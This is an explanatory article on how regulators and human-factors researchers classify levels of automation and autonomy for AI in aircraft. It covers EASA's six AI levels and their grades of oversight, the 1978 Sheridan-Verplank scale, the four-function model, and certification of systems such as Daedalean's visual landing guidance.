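# Levels of automation and autonomy for AI in aircraft

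## Pilots, automation and the approval of aircraft systems

Regulators and researchers sort aircraft systems into levels of automation and autonomy, according to how much of the deciding and acting a machine does and how far a person can step in. The best-developed scheme for artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft for the European Union and drafts the technical rules they must meet. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation and certifies aircraft.

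Levels of automation and autonomy are meant to distinguish cases like the following three landings. In each, a camera films the ground ahead and a computer finds the runway in the image. In the assisted landing, the computer draws the runway on a display and the pilot lands by hand. In the watched landing, the computer steers the aircraft down while the pilot monitors it and can go around (break off the landing and climb away). In the unattended landing, the computer steers the same path with the same accuracy, but nobody on board or on the ground can intervene.

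Automation is the use of a machine to do a task that a person did or could do. The assisted landing is slightly automated, since the machine finds the runway, which the pilot previously did by eye. The watched and unattended landings are both highly automated, to the same degree. They differ in autonomy, even if every movement of the controls is the same. Autonomy is the degree to which a system decides and acts without a person's approval or intervention.

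EASA uses "authority" to mean the ability to make decisions without approval from the other member of the human-machine pair. During the watched landing, the computer has authority over each small correction of pitch and bank, because nobody approves them individually, and the pilot keeps authority over whether to land. Going around is an override, which is an intervention by the end user (the person who operates with the system in service, here the pilot) that stops or replaces the system's decision or action. The assisted landing needs no override, because a pilot who distrusts the drawn runway can ignore it.

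Aviation documents do not consistently distinguish automation from autonomy. For example, the definition that accompanies the flight-deck rules in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* describes automation as the "autonomous execution of a task" that the crew has started with a high-level control action.

### What the cockpit already automates

The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter for pilots, describes what happens when an air traffic controller assigns a heading of 270 degrees, due west, and the pilot selects it with a knob. A computer called the flight director takes the current heading and bank angle from the aircraft's sensors, then calculates which way to turn, how far, and at what bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less. It displays the result as command bars on the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows pitch and roll against the horizon. A pilot flying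 by hand keeps the aircraft symbol lined up with the bars. If the pilot engages the autopilot instead, electromechanical devices called servos move the control surfaces to follow the same cues.

The flight management system (FMS) works a layer above both. It holds the route as a series of waypoints and switches to the next one when the aircraft reaches each, so the pilot no longer has to dial in every leg. With the FMS supplying the route and the autopilot flying it, the pilot mostly manages the systems.

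Pressing one button switches this equipment from advising the pilot to carrying out that advice. The flight director's computation does not change. Pilots sometimes lose track of whether the autopilot is carrying out the cues or has left them for the pilot to follow, which the FAA lists as a common error.

This equipment does a lot of the flying but has little autonomy. An autopilot in heading mode holds the selected heading "until fuel starvation", as the FAA puts it, regardless of the route in the FMS. If the pilot commands a climb rate that the engine cannot support, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall. The pilot has to judge whether the autopilot is doing the right thing, so the FAA tells pilots to confirm which mode they have engaged, check that the aircraft is following the intended track, and stay ready to fly manually.

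It also tells pilots not to "help" an engaged autopilot by pushing on the controls. In some cases the autopilot has responded to that pressure as if it were caused by adverse flying conditions and trimmed the aircraft to its limit, and more than a few of these events ended in a total loss of control and a crash. A pilot who overrides the autopilot therefore has to take over completely, so that the two are never flying the aircraft at the same time.

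### Who answers for the flight

The law puts a person in charge of an aircraft, whatever its equipment. The American rule, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in that part of the regulations as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the deviation in writing if the FAA asks. AOPA's *Who's the boss* quotes the legal definition of the role, which adds responsibility for the safety of the flight.

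"Final authority" in this rule is legal, while authority in EASA's sense is operational, and a pilot can hand over operational authority while keeping legal authority. An autopilot holding a heading continually makes small decisions that nobody approves, and the pilot in command is responsible for all of them. This seems fair as long as the pilot can take those decisions back.

Equipment rules protect the pilot's ability to override automation. European rules for large aeroplanes require flight-deck equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously, and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The American rule on autopilots, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, is more concrete. It requires a quick-disengagement control for the autopilot on both control wheels. The manufacturer must also assess what would happen if the autopilot failed to disengage when the pilot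 commanded it to.

In an unattended landing, no one is there to press the button. EASA's *Concept Paper* of March 2024, the second issue of its guidance on machine learning (Issue 02), treats accountability as unaffected when a system assists a person or acts under a person's full oversight. EASA has deferred the question of accountability for systems with full authority, noting only that the transfer will need specific thought.

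### How an aircraft system gets approved

Approval begins with what a system is for, before anyone looks at how it works. Early in the design, the manufacturer carries out a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft and its systems stopped, went wrong, or responded normally to abnormal external conditions. Each harmful outcome is called a failure condition. The engineers must also consider combinations, since two failure conditions that are minor or major alone can be hazardous together.

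They then grade each failure condition by its effects. The targets below come from AMC 25.1309, EASA's guidance on acceptable means of compliance (AMC) with its general rule on systems in large aeroplanes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) has the same grades and limits.

| Grade | Typical effect | May be no more frequent than | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
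| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ or less (for reference; no calculation needed) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to perform reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
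| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

Failure conditions with no effect on safety have no target.

The figure of one in a billion is partly arbitrary. EASA explains that serious accidents from operational and airframe causes historically happened about once per million flight hours, and that aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse, so the probability of a serious accident from all its system failures together should not exceed 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Nobody can check that total until every system on the aircraft has been analysed, so the regulators assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

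A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours in total. A failure condition at the limit would have roughly a one-in-eleven chance of ever occurring in that fleet. If each aircraft had a hundred such conditions, the fleet could expect nine accidents.

No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA counts meeting the probability targets as evidence for approving a design, but not necessarily as sufficient evidence.

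Suppose the runway-finding computer places the runway fifty metres to the left of its true position. During an assisted landing on a clear day, the pilot sees the mismatch through the windscreen, and the effect is probably minor. During an unattended landing, the aircraft touches down fifty metres too far to the left, and a failure that prevents a safe landing normally counts as catastrophic. The same error in the same program can get different grades because the grade depends on how the function is used, including whether a person is ready to catch the error.

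Both regulators consider it infeasible to put a probability on crew error, so the safety analysis of a landing watched by a pilot does not treat the pilot as a component with a failure rate. Instead, the manufacturer checks with pilots and human-factors specialists that the crew will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. If so, and if the action does not overload the crew, the manufacturer counts it as done in the analysis. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. The pilot therefore gets either full credit or none. This method is coarse, and much of what a level of automation can mean for safety depends on it.

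These probabilities suit parts that break, but no failure rate describes a programming mistake, which is in every copy of the program from the first day. Engineers can find such mistakes in simple equipment by testing it exhaustively. They cannot do this for complex systems, either because nobody can list all the states the system might enter or because there would be too many tests. Regulators instead accept development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation.

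The severity of the possible failure determines how rigorous that work must be. This rigour is expressed as an assurance level, called the DAL (development assurance level) for a system and the IDAL for a single item of hardware or software within it. By convention, the levels are A for failures that could be catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for failures that would not affect safety. If the architecture includes two independently developed items that protect against a mistake leading to disaster, EASA accepts that the manufacturer may take credit for this when assigning levels, which can reduce the rigour required.

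### Written rules and learned models

Development assurance assumes that someone has written down how the system should behave. For a turn to 270 degrees, for example, engineers specified how a difference in heading becomes a bank angle, programmers turned the specification into code, and a reviewer can trace the specification to the code and back. Most cockpit automation in service is rule-based software of this kind, including the usual flight director, autopilot and flight management system. It contains no AI of the kind that concerns regulators.

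In supervised learning, the main subject of Issue 02, developers train a model to recognise runways using images in which people have labelled the runway, rather than writing the rules themselves. The model makes a prediction for each image, a cost function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. After many rounds the model may find runways very well, but what it has learned is stored as a large set of numerical parameters, so a reviewer cannot read the code to find out why it rejected a particular strip of tarmac.

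EASA concludes that existing development assurance methods do not fit the learning process. More of the proof has to come from showing that the data are correct and represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and that the model performs well on images it was not trained on. Good performance on new images is hard to prove, and EASA at first accepts learned components only at the less demanding assurance levels.

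A learned model can also make errors when nothing has broken. It might misread a wet runway at dusk even though the computer is working properly and the programmers made no identifiable mistake. The functional hazard assessment can accommodate such errors because it covers normal responses to abnormal conditions, but it is much harder to show that their probability is anywhere near 10⁻⁹.

The term "AI" does not mark this boundary clearly. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) adopts a definition from the draft of the European Union's AI Act, covering technology that pursues human-defined objectives by generating outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment. Taken literally, this definition covers an autopilot. The roadmap also includes logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules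 and stored knowledge and so are much closer to conventional software than neural networks are. EASA says in Issue 02 that it is not targeting rule-based algorithms it has already certified, and that it will define the limits of the scope for each technique in turn. This is a sensible policy, but it does not provide a general boundary.

### Two things a level could measure

A level assigned to an aircraft system could describe either how much the system does or how much proof it needs. Under the existing rules for large aeroplanes, the two do not always rise together.

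An attitude display needs far more proof for approval than a passenger entertainment system, even though the entertainment system does more unsupervised. The display moves no control surface and makes no decisions, but EASA expects a dangerously wrong reading without a warning to be extremely remote, the same standard as for a hazardous failure. In general, it counts an error of more than 5 degrees in pitch or 10 degrees in roll as dangerous. The entertainment system can run for a whole flight with no pilot supervising it, and its manufacturer mainly has to show that it cannot endanger the aircraft or disturb important systems.

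## The scales from human factors research: ten levels and four functions

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, developed scales of automation before approving AI became a problem. The scales describe how a person and a machine divide a job, but don't cover how much proof the machine needs. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and the vehicles' mechanical arms. Divers could not safely go much deeper, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work alone. Sheridan and Verplank therefore favoured supervisory control, in which a person gives tasks to a machine and monitors how it carries them out.

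A student in their laboratory at MIT was then building such a system. The operator guided a mechanical arm through unscrewing a nut and stored the steps. The computer could then repeat them at the press of a button until the nut came free. The operator could take over by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

### Ten levels for a single decision

In the 1970s people tended to think of a system as either automated or not. Sheridan recalls in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (2017) that the levels were meant to counter this idea. The 1978 table ran to three pages and described ten ways for a person and a computer to settle on an action and carry it out. In outline:

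| Level | Who finds the options | Who selects one | What lets the action start | What the person hears afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | The person starts it | – |
| 2 | Computer | Person | The person starts it | – |
| 3 | Computer | Person, after a suggestion from the computer | The person starts it | – |
| 4 | Computer | Computer, but the person may decline | The person starts it | – |
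| 5 | Computer | Computer | The person approves | – |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | The person has good warning and does not stop it | – |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Nothing further | Always a report |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Nothing further | A report if the person asks |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Nothing further | A report if the computer decides to give one |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | The computer decides that the job needs doing | A report if the computer decides to give one |

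If a passenger falls seriously ill and the aircraft has to divert, the computer at level 2 lists the airports within reach, and at level 3 it also recommends one. At level 5, it changes the route once the pilot accepts. At level 6, it changes the route unless the pilot refuses within, say, thirty seconds. At level 7, it changes the route and then tells the pilot.

The scale mixes how much work the computer does, how freely it acts, and how much it tells the person. From level 1 to level 4, the computer takes over finding and choosing options, which mostly increases automation. From level 4 to level 7, the person goes from approving the computer's choice to only being able to veto it, and then to having no say, which increases autonomy. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same work with the same freedom but tells the person less. For example, an aircraft that diverts without telling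 its pilot is no more automated than one that announces the change, though it is more alarming.

The original table made this mixture easier to see. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that it broke the levels down into elements such as requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. Arrows connected what the human did with what the computer did. Later authors usually reprinted a ten-line summary that describes only the computer's side. Some of the wording also changed, so that the level 10 computer in the common summary acts while "ignoring the human", whereas in the 1978 table it could still choose to inform the person. A revised version on PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, restores some of the human's side by having the person ask the computer for suggestions.

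The summary also omitted the title, which limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". A landing contains thousands of such steps. The watched landing has no single level, because the computer's small corrections are at around level 8 and the pilot's decision whether to land is at level 1.

Going around does not fit anywhere on the scale. Level 6 lets the person veto an action before it starts, but Johnson and colleagues note that the list of elements has no "stop", even though level 6 depends on stopping. The arm that unscrewed nuts had a stop button, so the omission was probably a mistake in the table, not a sign that stopping had been overlooked. Sheridan later remarked that readers had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

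### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

Other researchers tried scales with more than one dimension. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes a 1987 scheme in which Earl Wiener separated how much a computer monitors from how much it controls. He expected high workload and fatigue with both at the manual end, and boredom, complacency and eroding skill with both at the automatic end. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Mica Endsley and David Kaber (1999) divided control tasks into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and gave each job to the human, the computer or both. Intermediate levels appealed partly because they might keep the operator involved.

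The model that most influenced aviation came a year later, in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It simplifies how a person handles a task into four functions: taking in information, making sense of it, deciding what to do and doing it. A machine can take over any of these functions to any degree, so a system has a profile of four levels, one for each function, instead of a single overall level.

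Information acquisition covers sensing and registering data. With little automation, a machine might point a sensor where the operator wants it. With more, it highlights what seems important, and with still more, it filters the data, so the operator never sees what it rejected.

Information analysis means drawing inferences from the data. A cockpit display that projects where the aircraft will be in a minute automates a little of this, and a system that combines speed, height and position into a single warning automates more.

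Decision selection means choosing among possible actions. It differs from analysis because a choice depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are, as well as how likely. For example, a pilot or system that has inferred that the ground is close must still decide whether to climb. The ten levels of 1978 mostly describe this function.

Action implementation means carrying out the chosen action in place of the person's hand or voice. The flight director and the autopilot differ only in this function.

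### The profile of a ground proximity warning

A ground proximity warning system alerts pilots who are about to fly into the ground. The classic version measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter. It uses that height, the rate of descent, and the positions of the landing gear and flaps to determine whether the aircraft is approaching the ground too fast or is too low for its configuration. If the danger is serious enough, a recorded voice orders the crew to pull up, but the system does not move the controls itself.

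The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on some American fighters goes further. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up by itself.

| Function | Ground proximity warning | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Fully automated | Fully automated |
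| Information analysis | Highly automated | Highly automated |
| Decision selection | Recommends one manoeuvre, which the pilot may decline | Chooses the manoeuvre and when to begin |
| Action implementation | None; the pilot flies the manoeuvre | Flies the manoeuvre; the pilot can override it |

On the 1978 scale, the warning system would be at about level 4 and Auto GCAS at about level 7. These levels reflect the difference in the last two rows but don't show that the two systems are almost equally automated in the first two.

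Even this profile is too simple, because it changes with the message the system plays. "Sink rate" means that the aircraft is descending too fast and leaves the remedy to the crew, so it belongs to analysis. "Pull up" prescribes a manoeuvre, so it belongs to decision selection. Airlines train crews to respond to "pull up" immediately and look for the cause afterwards, at least when they cannot see the ground clearly. The pilot can in principle decline the recommendation, but has good reason to follow it.

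With profiles, one system is more automated than another if it is at least as automated in every function and more automated in at least one. Auto GCAS is more automated than the warning system by this measure, because it is ahead in two functions and at least equal in the others. An autopilot holding a heading cannot be ranked against the warning system, because it implements actions but detects far less about the danger ahead. The profiles therefore form a partial order, in which some pairs of systems cannot be ranked. Reducing a profile to a single number requires deciding how much each function counts, and the model does not provide those weights.

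It did not provide a detailed scale for each function either. Researchers in SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, later developed such scales after analysing 26 automated functions on the ground and in aircraft. They gave acquisition and analysis five levels of automation each, decision selection six, and action implementation eight.

Automating the last two functions may soon matter for civil pilots too. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) presents a roadmap for certifying automatic recovery in Part 23 aircraft, the American category for smaller aeroplanes. The roadmap is not FAA policy.

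### How to choose a degree

Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as "an objective basis" for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The designer takes a function, proposes a degree of automation and then considers what this would do to the operator. The main criteria are four effects on the person:

- mental workload, which automation can reduce but can also increase, for instance if it needs a lot of programming at a busy moment;
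- situation awareness, meaning the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next;
- complacency, when the operator checks too little because the automation usually works;
- loss of skill, when the operator no longer practises the task.

If one of these effects is unacceptable, the designer tries another degree of automation and checks again. The designer then applies secondary criteria that may change the choice, including the reliability of the automation, the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and how easily the system fits with other systems.

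The model generally calls for more automation of information handling than of decisions. It allows a high degree of automation for acquiring and analysing information if the results are reliable. For decisions that could do serious harm, it usually limits automation to recommending an action, except when a person would have too little time to respond.

The ground proximity warning does well by these criteria. It adds nothing to the crew's workload while it is silent, and the pilots keep their flying skills because they still fly the aircraft. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary climb. If the system flew the manoeuvre itself, a false alarm could throw passengers about or send the aircraft towards other traffic.

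Auto GCAS relies on the exception for urgent cases, since it acts only when the pilot has almost no time left. Relying on that exception would be harder in an airliner. Because an airliner cannot pull up as sharply as a fighter, an automatic recovery would have to begin earlier, when the pilots might still have the situation under control.

Calling this method "objective" is an overstatement, because the criteria only identify what a designer should examine. A designer who finds that a system lowers workload but erodes skill still has to judge which matters more.

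### Support and automatic performance in HARVIS

Regulators need boundaries between levels of automation, even if designers can treat it as a matter of degree. One useful boundary came from HARVIS, a European research project on AI assistants for the cockpit. According to Skylife Engineering's *Human Aircraft Roadmap for a Virtual Intelligent System*, the project ran from 2019 to 2021, and its central question was how to support pilots making decisions in complex situations.

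According to *Human Aircraft Roadmap for Virtual Intelligent System*, an entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, the project team planned to start by analysing cockpit operations in large airliners such as the A320, A350 and A380. It wanted to find out how pilots interpret data in particular conditions, and when they make decisions together or with assistance. The eventual aim, according to CORDIS's summary of the results, was an assistant that could allow one pilot to fly an aircraft that now needs two. The team chose two use cases to develop, and its publications describe one assistant that helps to reroute a flight and another for unstabilised approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway without the right speed, path or configuration.

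HARVIS separated automation that supports a person in performing a function from automation that performs the function itself. In the diversion, an assistant that ranks the airports supports the pilot's decision. If it selected an airport and changed the route without asking the pilot, it would automate both the decision and the action. Both versions might use the same model and produce the same ranking.

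This replaces a gradual scale with the question of whether the machine helps with each function or performs it, which an applicant can answer and an inspector can check. EASA built its AI levels on this distinction. However, it groups very different kinds of help together. An assistant that shows every reachable airport and one that shows a single recommendation both count as support, although the second has much more influence on where the aircraft goes.

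### Objections to levels, and some replies

Many researchers think levels are a poor way to describe automation, and some would abandon them. Critics often call the levels "levels of autonomy", even when they mean the 1978 scale of automation.

One problem is that a system's level depends on how its designer defines the task, and almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American competition for driverless cars. Some entries could follow a road but could not deal with traffic, so they seemed semi-autonomous. If the task had been to follow an empty road, the same cars would have been fully autonomous.

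This matters even more to a regulator than to a researcher, because an applicant may benefit from a lower level. The maker of a landing system could describe it as a set of small aids or as a machine that lands the aircraft. A regulator therefore has to define the size of the task before assigning a level, and the natural choice is the high-level task, meaning the task as the pilot encounters it.

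The order of the levels is also open to dispute. A computer that finds options can limit the person's choice, even though this seems a lesser role than selecting an option. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power if the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are. For example, if a diversion assistant leaves the nearest suitable airport off its list, the pilot makes the final choice but can't choose that airport.

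The word "autonomy" is also ambiguous, since it can mean self-sufficiency (doing the job without help) or self-directedness (freedom from outside control). Johnson's group considers a machine that finds options, selects an action and starts it, but only when a person requests or approves each stage. The machine is fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed, yet it would get a number near the middle of the scale.

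The four-function model answers part of this objection because it no longer places finding options and starting actions on a single scale. Johnson and colleagues think this change is too small because it still leaves out how the person and the machine depend on each other. A regulator who imposes stricter requirements at higher levels still faces the original problem. This approach is fair only if higher levels need more scrutiny, and a powerful filter at a low level is a plausible exception.

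In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy because they draw attention to the computer instead of to what the computer and its operator can achieve together. It proposed that designers state explicitly which decisions belong to the human and which to the machine, and recognise that this division may differ between phases of a mission and between an operator and a commander. In aviation, the division can change in seconds, for example when a pilot disengages the autopilot, and a static level for the whole aircraft would not reflect that change.

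Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and Johnson went further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). The myths include the beliefs that autonomy has a single dimension, that a machine can replace a person without changing the rest of the work, and that full autonomy is always desirable. They also reject levels as a scientific basis for planning the development of autonomous systems.

The other side largely shares their complaint about substitution. Parasuraman and colleagues had also written that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, and Sheridan and Verplank had expected better computers to increase the need for good interaction between people and machines. The two sides disagree about whether a scale helps anyone act on this.

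Johnson and colleagues give an example of what a level can leave out. A machine finds options, then waits for the human to ask it to select one. If the designer removes the request, the machine goes straight from finding to selecting, and its level rises. The human also loses the chance to direct the choice and a view of the options. A list of what each party needs from the other would show both losses. This seems a fair criticism of using levels alone, but a designer could use both levels and such a list.

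The complaint about planning applies to Europe because EASA has organised its guidance by level. It addressed assistance to humans first, then human-AI teaming, and treats that work as a baseline for more advanced automation. This order makes sense where systems at lower levels are easier to approve, as they often will be. It makes less sense for equipment like the attitude display, which does little but needs a lot of proof before approval.

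Johnson also objects that levels do not help designers, who can only build something, try it, build something else and compare. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan replies that the 1978 report was never intended to give guidance on design. That is a good defence of the original scale, but not of the 2000 model, which he and his co-authors offered as a basis for design decisions. Regulators can largely ignore the objection because they classify designs that others have already proposed.

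In *Issues in Human–Automation Interaction Modeling* (2018), Kaber, who had helped create the 1999 taxonomy, challenged the evidence that levels of automation predict how people will perform. Much of that evidence came from simplified laboratory tasks. He also doubted that a model based on how people process information could explain how operators behave in complex workplaces, where other influences matter too.

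The published replies to Kaber's critique were divided. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of it, including his call to move from artificial situations towards the problems that designers of real operating environments face. They called the gap between the models' predictions and what happens in real life frustrating. Wickens, who helped develop the four-function model, defended it in *Automation Stages and Levels, 20 Years After* as a useful way to organise research on human performance.

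Endsley states her position in the title of her reply, *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. She has a point, even after Kaber's criticism, because every designer has to decide how much the machine will do, whether or not anyone calls the result a level. This supports using levels to describe designs, but it does not show that a level predicts how well a pilot will notice an error.

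Kaber's criticism matters most when a regulator uses levels to judge safety. A regulator that treats a supervised system as safer because a pilot is watching it is predicting how well the pilot will perform, and needs evidence from pilots using that system in realistic conditions. The criticism matters less if the level only determines which documents an applicant must submit, because that use requires no prediction about pilots.

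## The European AI levels and how a system is assigned to one

EASA uses its AI levels mainly to decide which parts of its guidance an applicant has to follow. In Issue 02, EASA describes their purpose as "merely" to give every branch of aviation a consistent reference, so a cockpit display, a tool for air traffic controllers and a program that looks for corrosion all share one scale. EASA uses the AI level alongside the assurance level, which depends on how dangerous a failure would be.

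EASA based its three main levels on the order in which industry expected to build AI systems, starting with systems that assist people, then systems that work with people as a team, and eventually more autonomous machines. It drew the boundaries using the four functions from Parasuraman and colleagues' model and the HARVIS distinction between supporting a person and performing a function automatically. It then added four grades of human oversight for the automatic functions.

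### Six levels and four grades of oversight

| Level | EASA's name | What the system contributes to the high-level task | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Helps the person to take in or analyse information | Full | A display that shows the pilot where the runway is |
| 1B | Human assistance | Helps the person to choose what to do | Full | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot checks |
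| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically, on the person's decision or on its own, under the person's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares the work with a single pilot |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, with a person in reserve | Limited, upon alerting | A fleet of drones whose operator can end one flight after an alert |
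| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, with nobody overseeing it | Not applicable | The unattended landing |

The examples for Levels 1A to 3A come from Issue 02. EASA gives none for Level 3B, but the unattended landing would belong there.

The four grades of oversight describe what the end user can still do once a function is automatic:

- **Directed** (Level 2A): the end user can monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
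- **Supervised** (Level 2B): the end user can still monitor the tasks and intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions and takes some actions in "relative independence". The two must keep a shared picture of the situation.
- **Safeguarded** (Level 3A): the end user oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions if safety or security requires it. Depending on the planned operation and on what has happened, the person may then take back partial or full authority.
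- **Non-supervised** (Level 3B): no end user takes part in the operation, so nobody can override the system.

From Level 1A to Level 2A, the system takes over more of the work while the person keeps full authority. From Level 2A to Level 3B, the system's work hardly changes, but the person's authority shrinks until no person is involved. The lower part of the scale therefore mostly measures automation and the upper part mostly autonomy, as on the 1978 scale.

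The term "full" slightly overstates the pilot's authority at Level 2A, because the computer still makes many small decisions without approval. EASA uses it because the pilot can check each decision and step in. In practice, the authority column depends more on whether the pilot can intervene than on whether the pilot must approve decisions. This creates a problem in Boeing's taxi case below.

### The classification procedure

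An applicant doesn't start with the table. EASA first asks for a description of the people, the job and the machine:

1. The applicant lists the end users who will interact with the system, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. The list also states whether each person cooperates with the system, collaborates with it or does neither.
2. For each end user, the applicant names the goals and high-level tasks that involve the system.
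3. The applicant defines the system itself. For aircraft, a system is a combination of related items arranged to perform a specific function.
4. The applicant writes a concept of operations, which is a detailed account of how people will use the system. It divides each high-level task into smaller tasks and allocates them to the person or the machine. It also sets out the operational domain and includes scenarios in which the system performs badly.
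5. The applicant breaks the system's functions down to the lowest level and identifies the parts that use machine learning.
6. The applicant compares the result with the table, chooses a level and justifies it.

Steps 2 and 4 depend on the difference between a goal, a high-level task and a task. In one of EASA's examples, a pilot and an AI-based system share the goal of managing the flight profile, which includes the high-level task "descend the aircraft". The system does the speed-related tasks, such as operating the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot handles attitude and trim. Either may do a given task, but not both at once. EASA wants the classification to be based on "descend the aircraft" because this is the highest level at which the pilot and the system interact.

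Four rules apply when the applicant chooses the level.

The applicant classifies only the AI-based system, leaving out tasks done by the person alone or by other systems without machine learning. A conventional autopilot therefore has no AI level, even if it does far more of the flying than a machine-learning system on the same aircraft.

The applicant must also avoid slicing the system into small functions. EASA's stated concern is that slicing would assign systems too high a level. For example, a system that taxis an aircraft might use a learned function to choose the brake pressure many times a second. No pilot could supervise each choice, so the braking function would look like Level 3B if considered separately. But it is only part of the taxiing task, which the pilot watches and can stop.

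If several levels apply because the system has several learned parts or contributes to several tasks, the system is assigned the highest one. For example, an assistant that draws a map, recommends a route and then steers along it is at Level 2A or above because it steers.

Finally, an applicant who is unsure which level applies must assume the higher one. This rule is useful because the boundaries between levels are not sharp. It also gives applicants less reason to describe a system vaguely. Later sections examine the disputes at each boundary.

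### Why the AI level stays the same in flight

EASA bases a system's AI level on the highest capability the system offers, so the level stays the same throughout a flight, whatever the system is doing. A scale of automation could instead give each mode of an autopilot its own number.

Developers need to know a system's AI level while they are planning how to collect data, train the model and test it, because the level helps to determine which of EASA's objectives they have to meet. They can't go back and collect better training data once a pilot is using the system.

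EASA distinguishes between the tasks a system has at a given time, which it calls the allocation pattern, and all the tasks the system could have, which it calls the allocation scheme. For example, a system that manages an aircraft's altitude may only monitor and adjust speed in the cruise, but may also control the flaps, ailerons and thrust in the initial climb. A level based on the allocation scheme stays the same throughout a flight, whereas one based on the pattern might rise and fall several times.

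A rarely used function can determine a system's level. Suppose a diversion assistant only ranks airports on ordinary flights, but can also divert and land the aircraft if both pilots lose consciousness. It would be at Level 3 from its first day in service, even if it only gave advice for thirty years. This is sensible for a regulator, since the emergency landing has to work the first time it is needed, but it can look harsh. A manufacturer that found the classification too burdensome could try to offer the emergency function as a separate system, as long as the two really were separate.

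A static level also partly addresses the Defense Science Board's complaint that the division of work changes during a mission. EASA uses the concept of operations, not the level, to describe who does what at each stage. An accident investigator would want to know what a system was doing at a particular moment, but couldn't tell that just from knowing it was Level 2B.

### Daedalean's visual landing guidance

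The Swiss company Daedalean developed a system much like the one in the assisted landing. It is designed for general aviation, which includes most small private aircraft, and for landings on hard-surfaced runways in daylight and good visibility. Its only external sensor is a forward-facing, high-resolution camera. The system finds runways in the camera's view, and the pilot selects one unless the flight plan already specifies it. On the final descent, the system shows how far the aircraft is from the intended glide path, sideways and vertically, as a radio-based instrument landing system would.

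The camera sends its pictures to a processing unit. Conventional software prepares each picture, a neural network locates the runway and works out its geometry, and then conventional software tracks the result and filters out errors. The cockpit display shows the guidance, along with an enlarged picture of the runway and the corners the system has detected. A pilot who sees a corner in the wrong place knows not to trust the guidance. Only the processing subsystem contains machine learning.

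EASA puts this system at Level 1A. The camera acquires information, the neural network and its surrounding software analyse it, and the pilot makes every decision and moves every control. According to EASA's justification, the system gives advisory information without suggesting any action or decision.

One of the system's listed functions, "to signal when a landing manoeuvre should be aborted", doesn't fit this justification. Such a signal is advice about a decision, like the "pull up" of a ground proximity warning, and would normally belong at Level 1B. EASA could reply that functions without machine learning do not count, and that this one is listed under the main processing unit, not the neural network. But if the signal depends on the neural network's output, it is hard to call it free of machine learning, and the rule about doubt would then favour Level 1B.

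EASA accepts that the display could contribute to failures graded as hazardous, even though it is at the lowest level on the scale.

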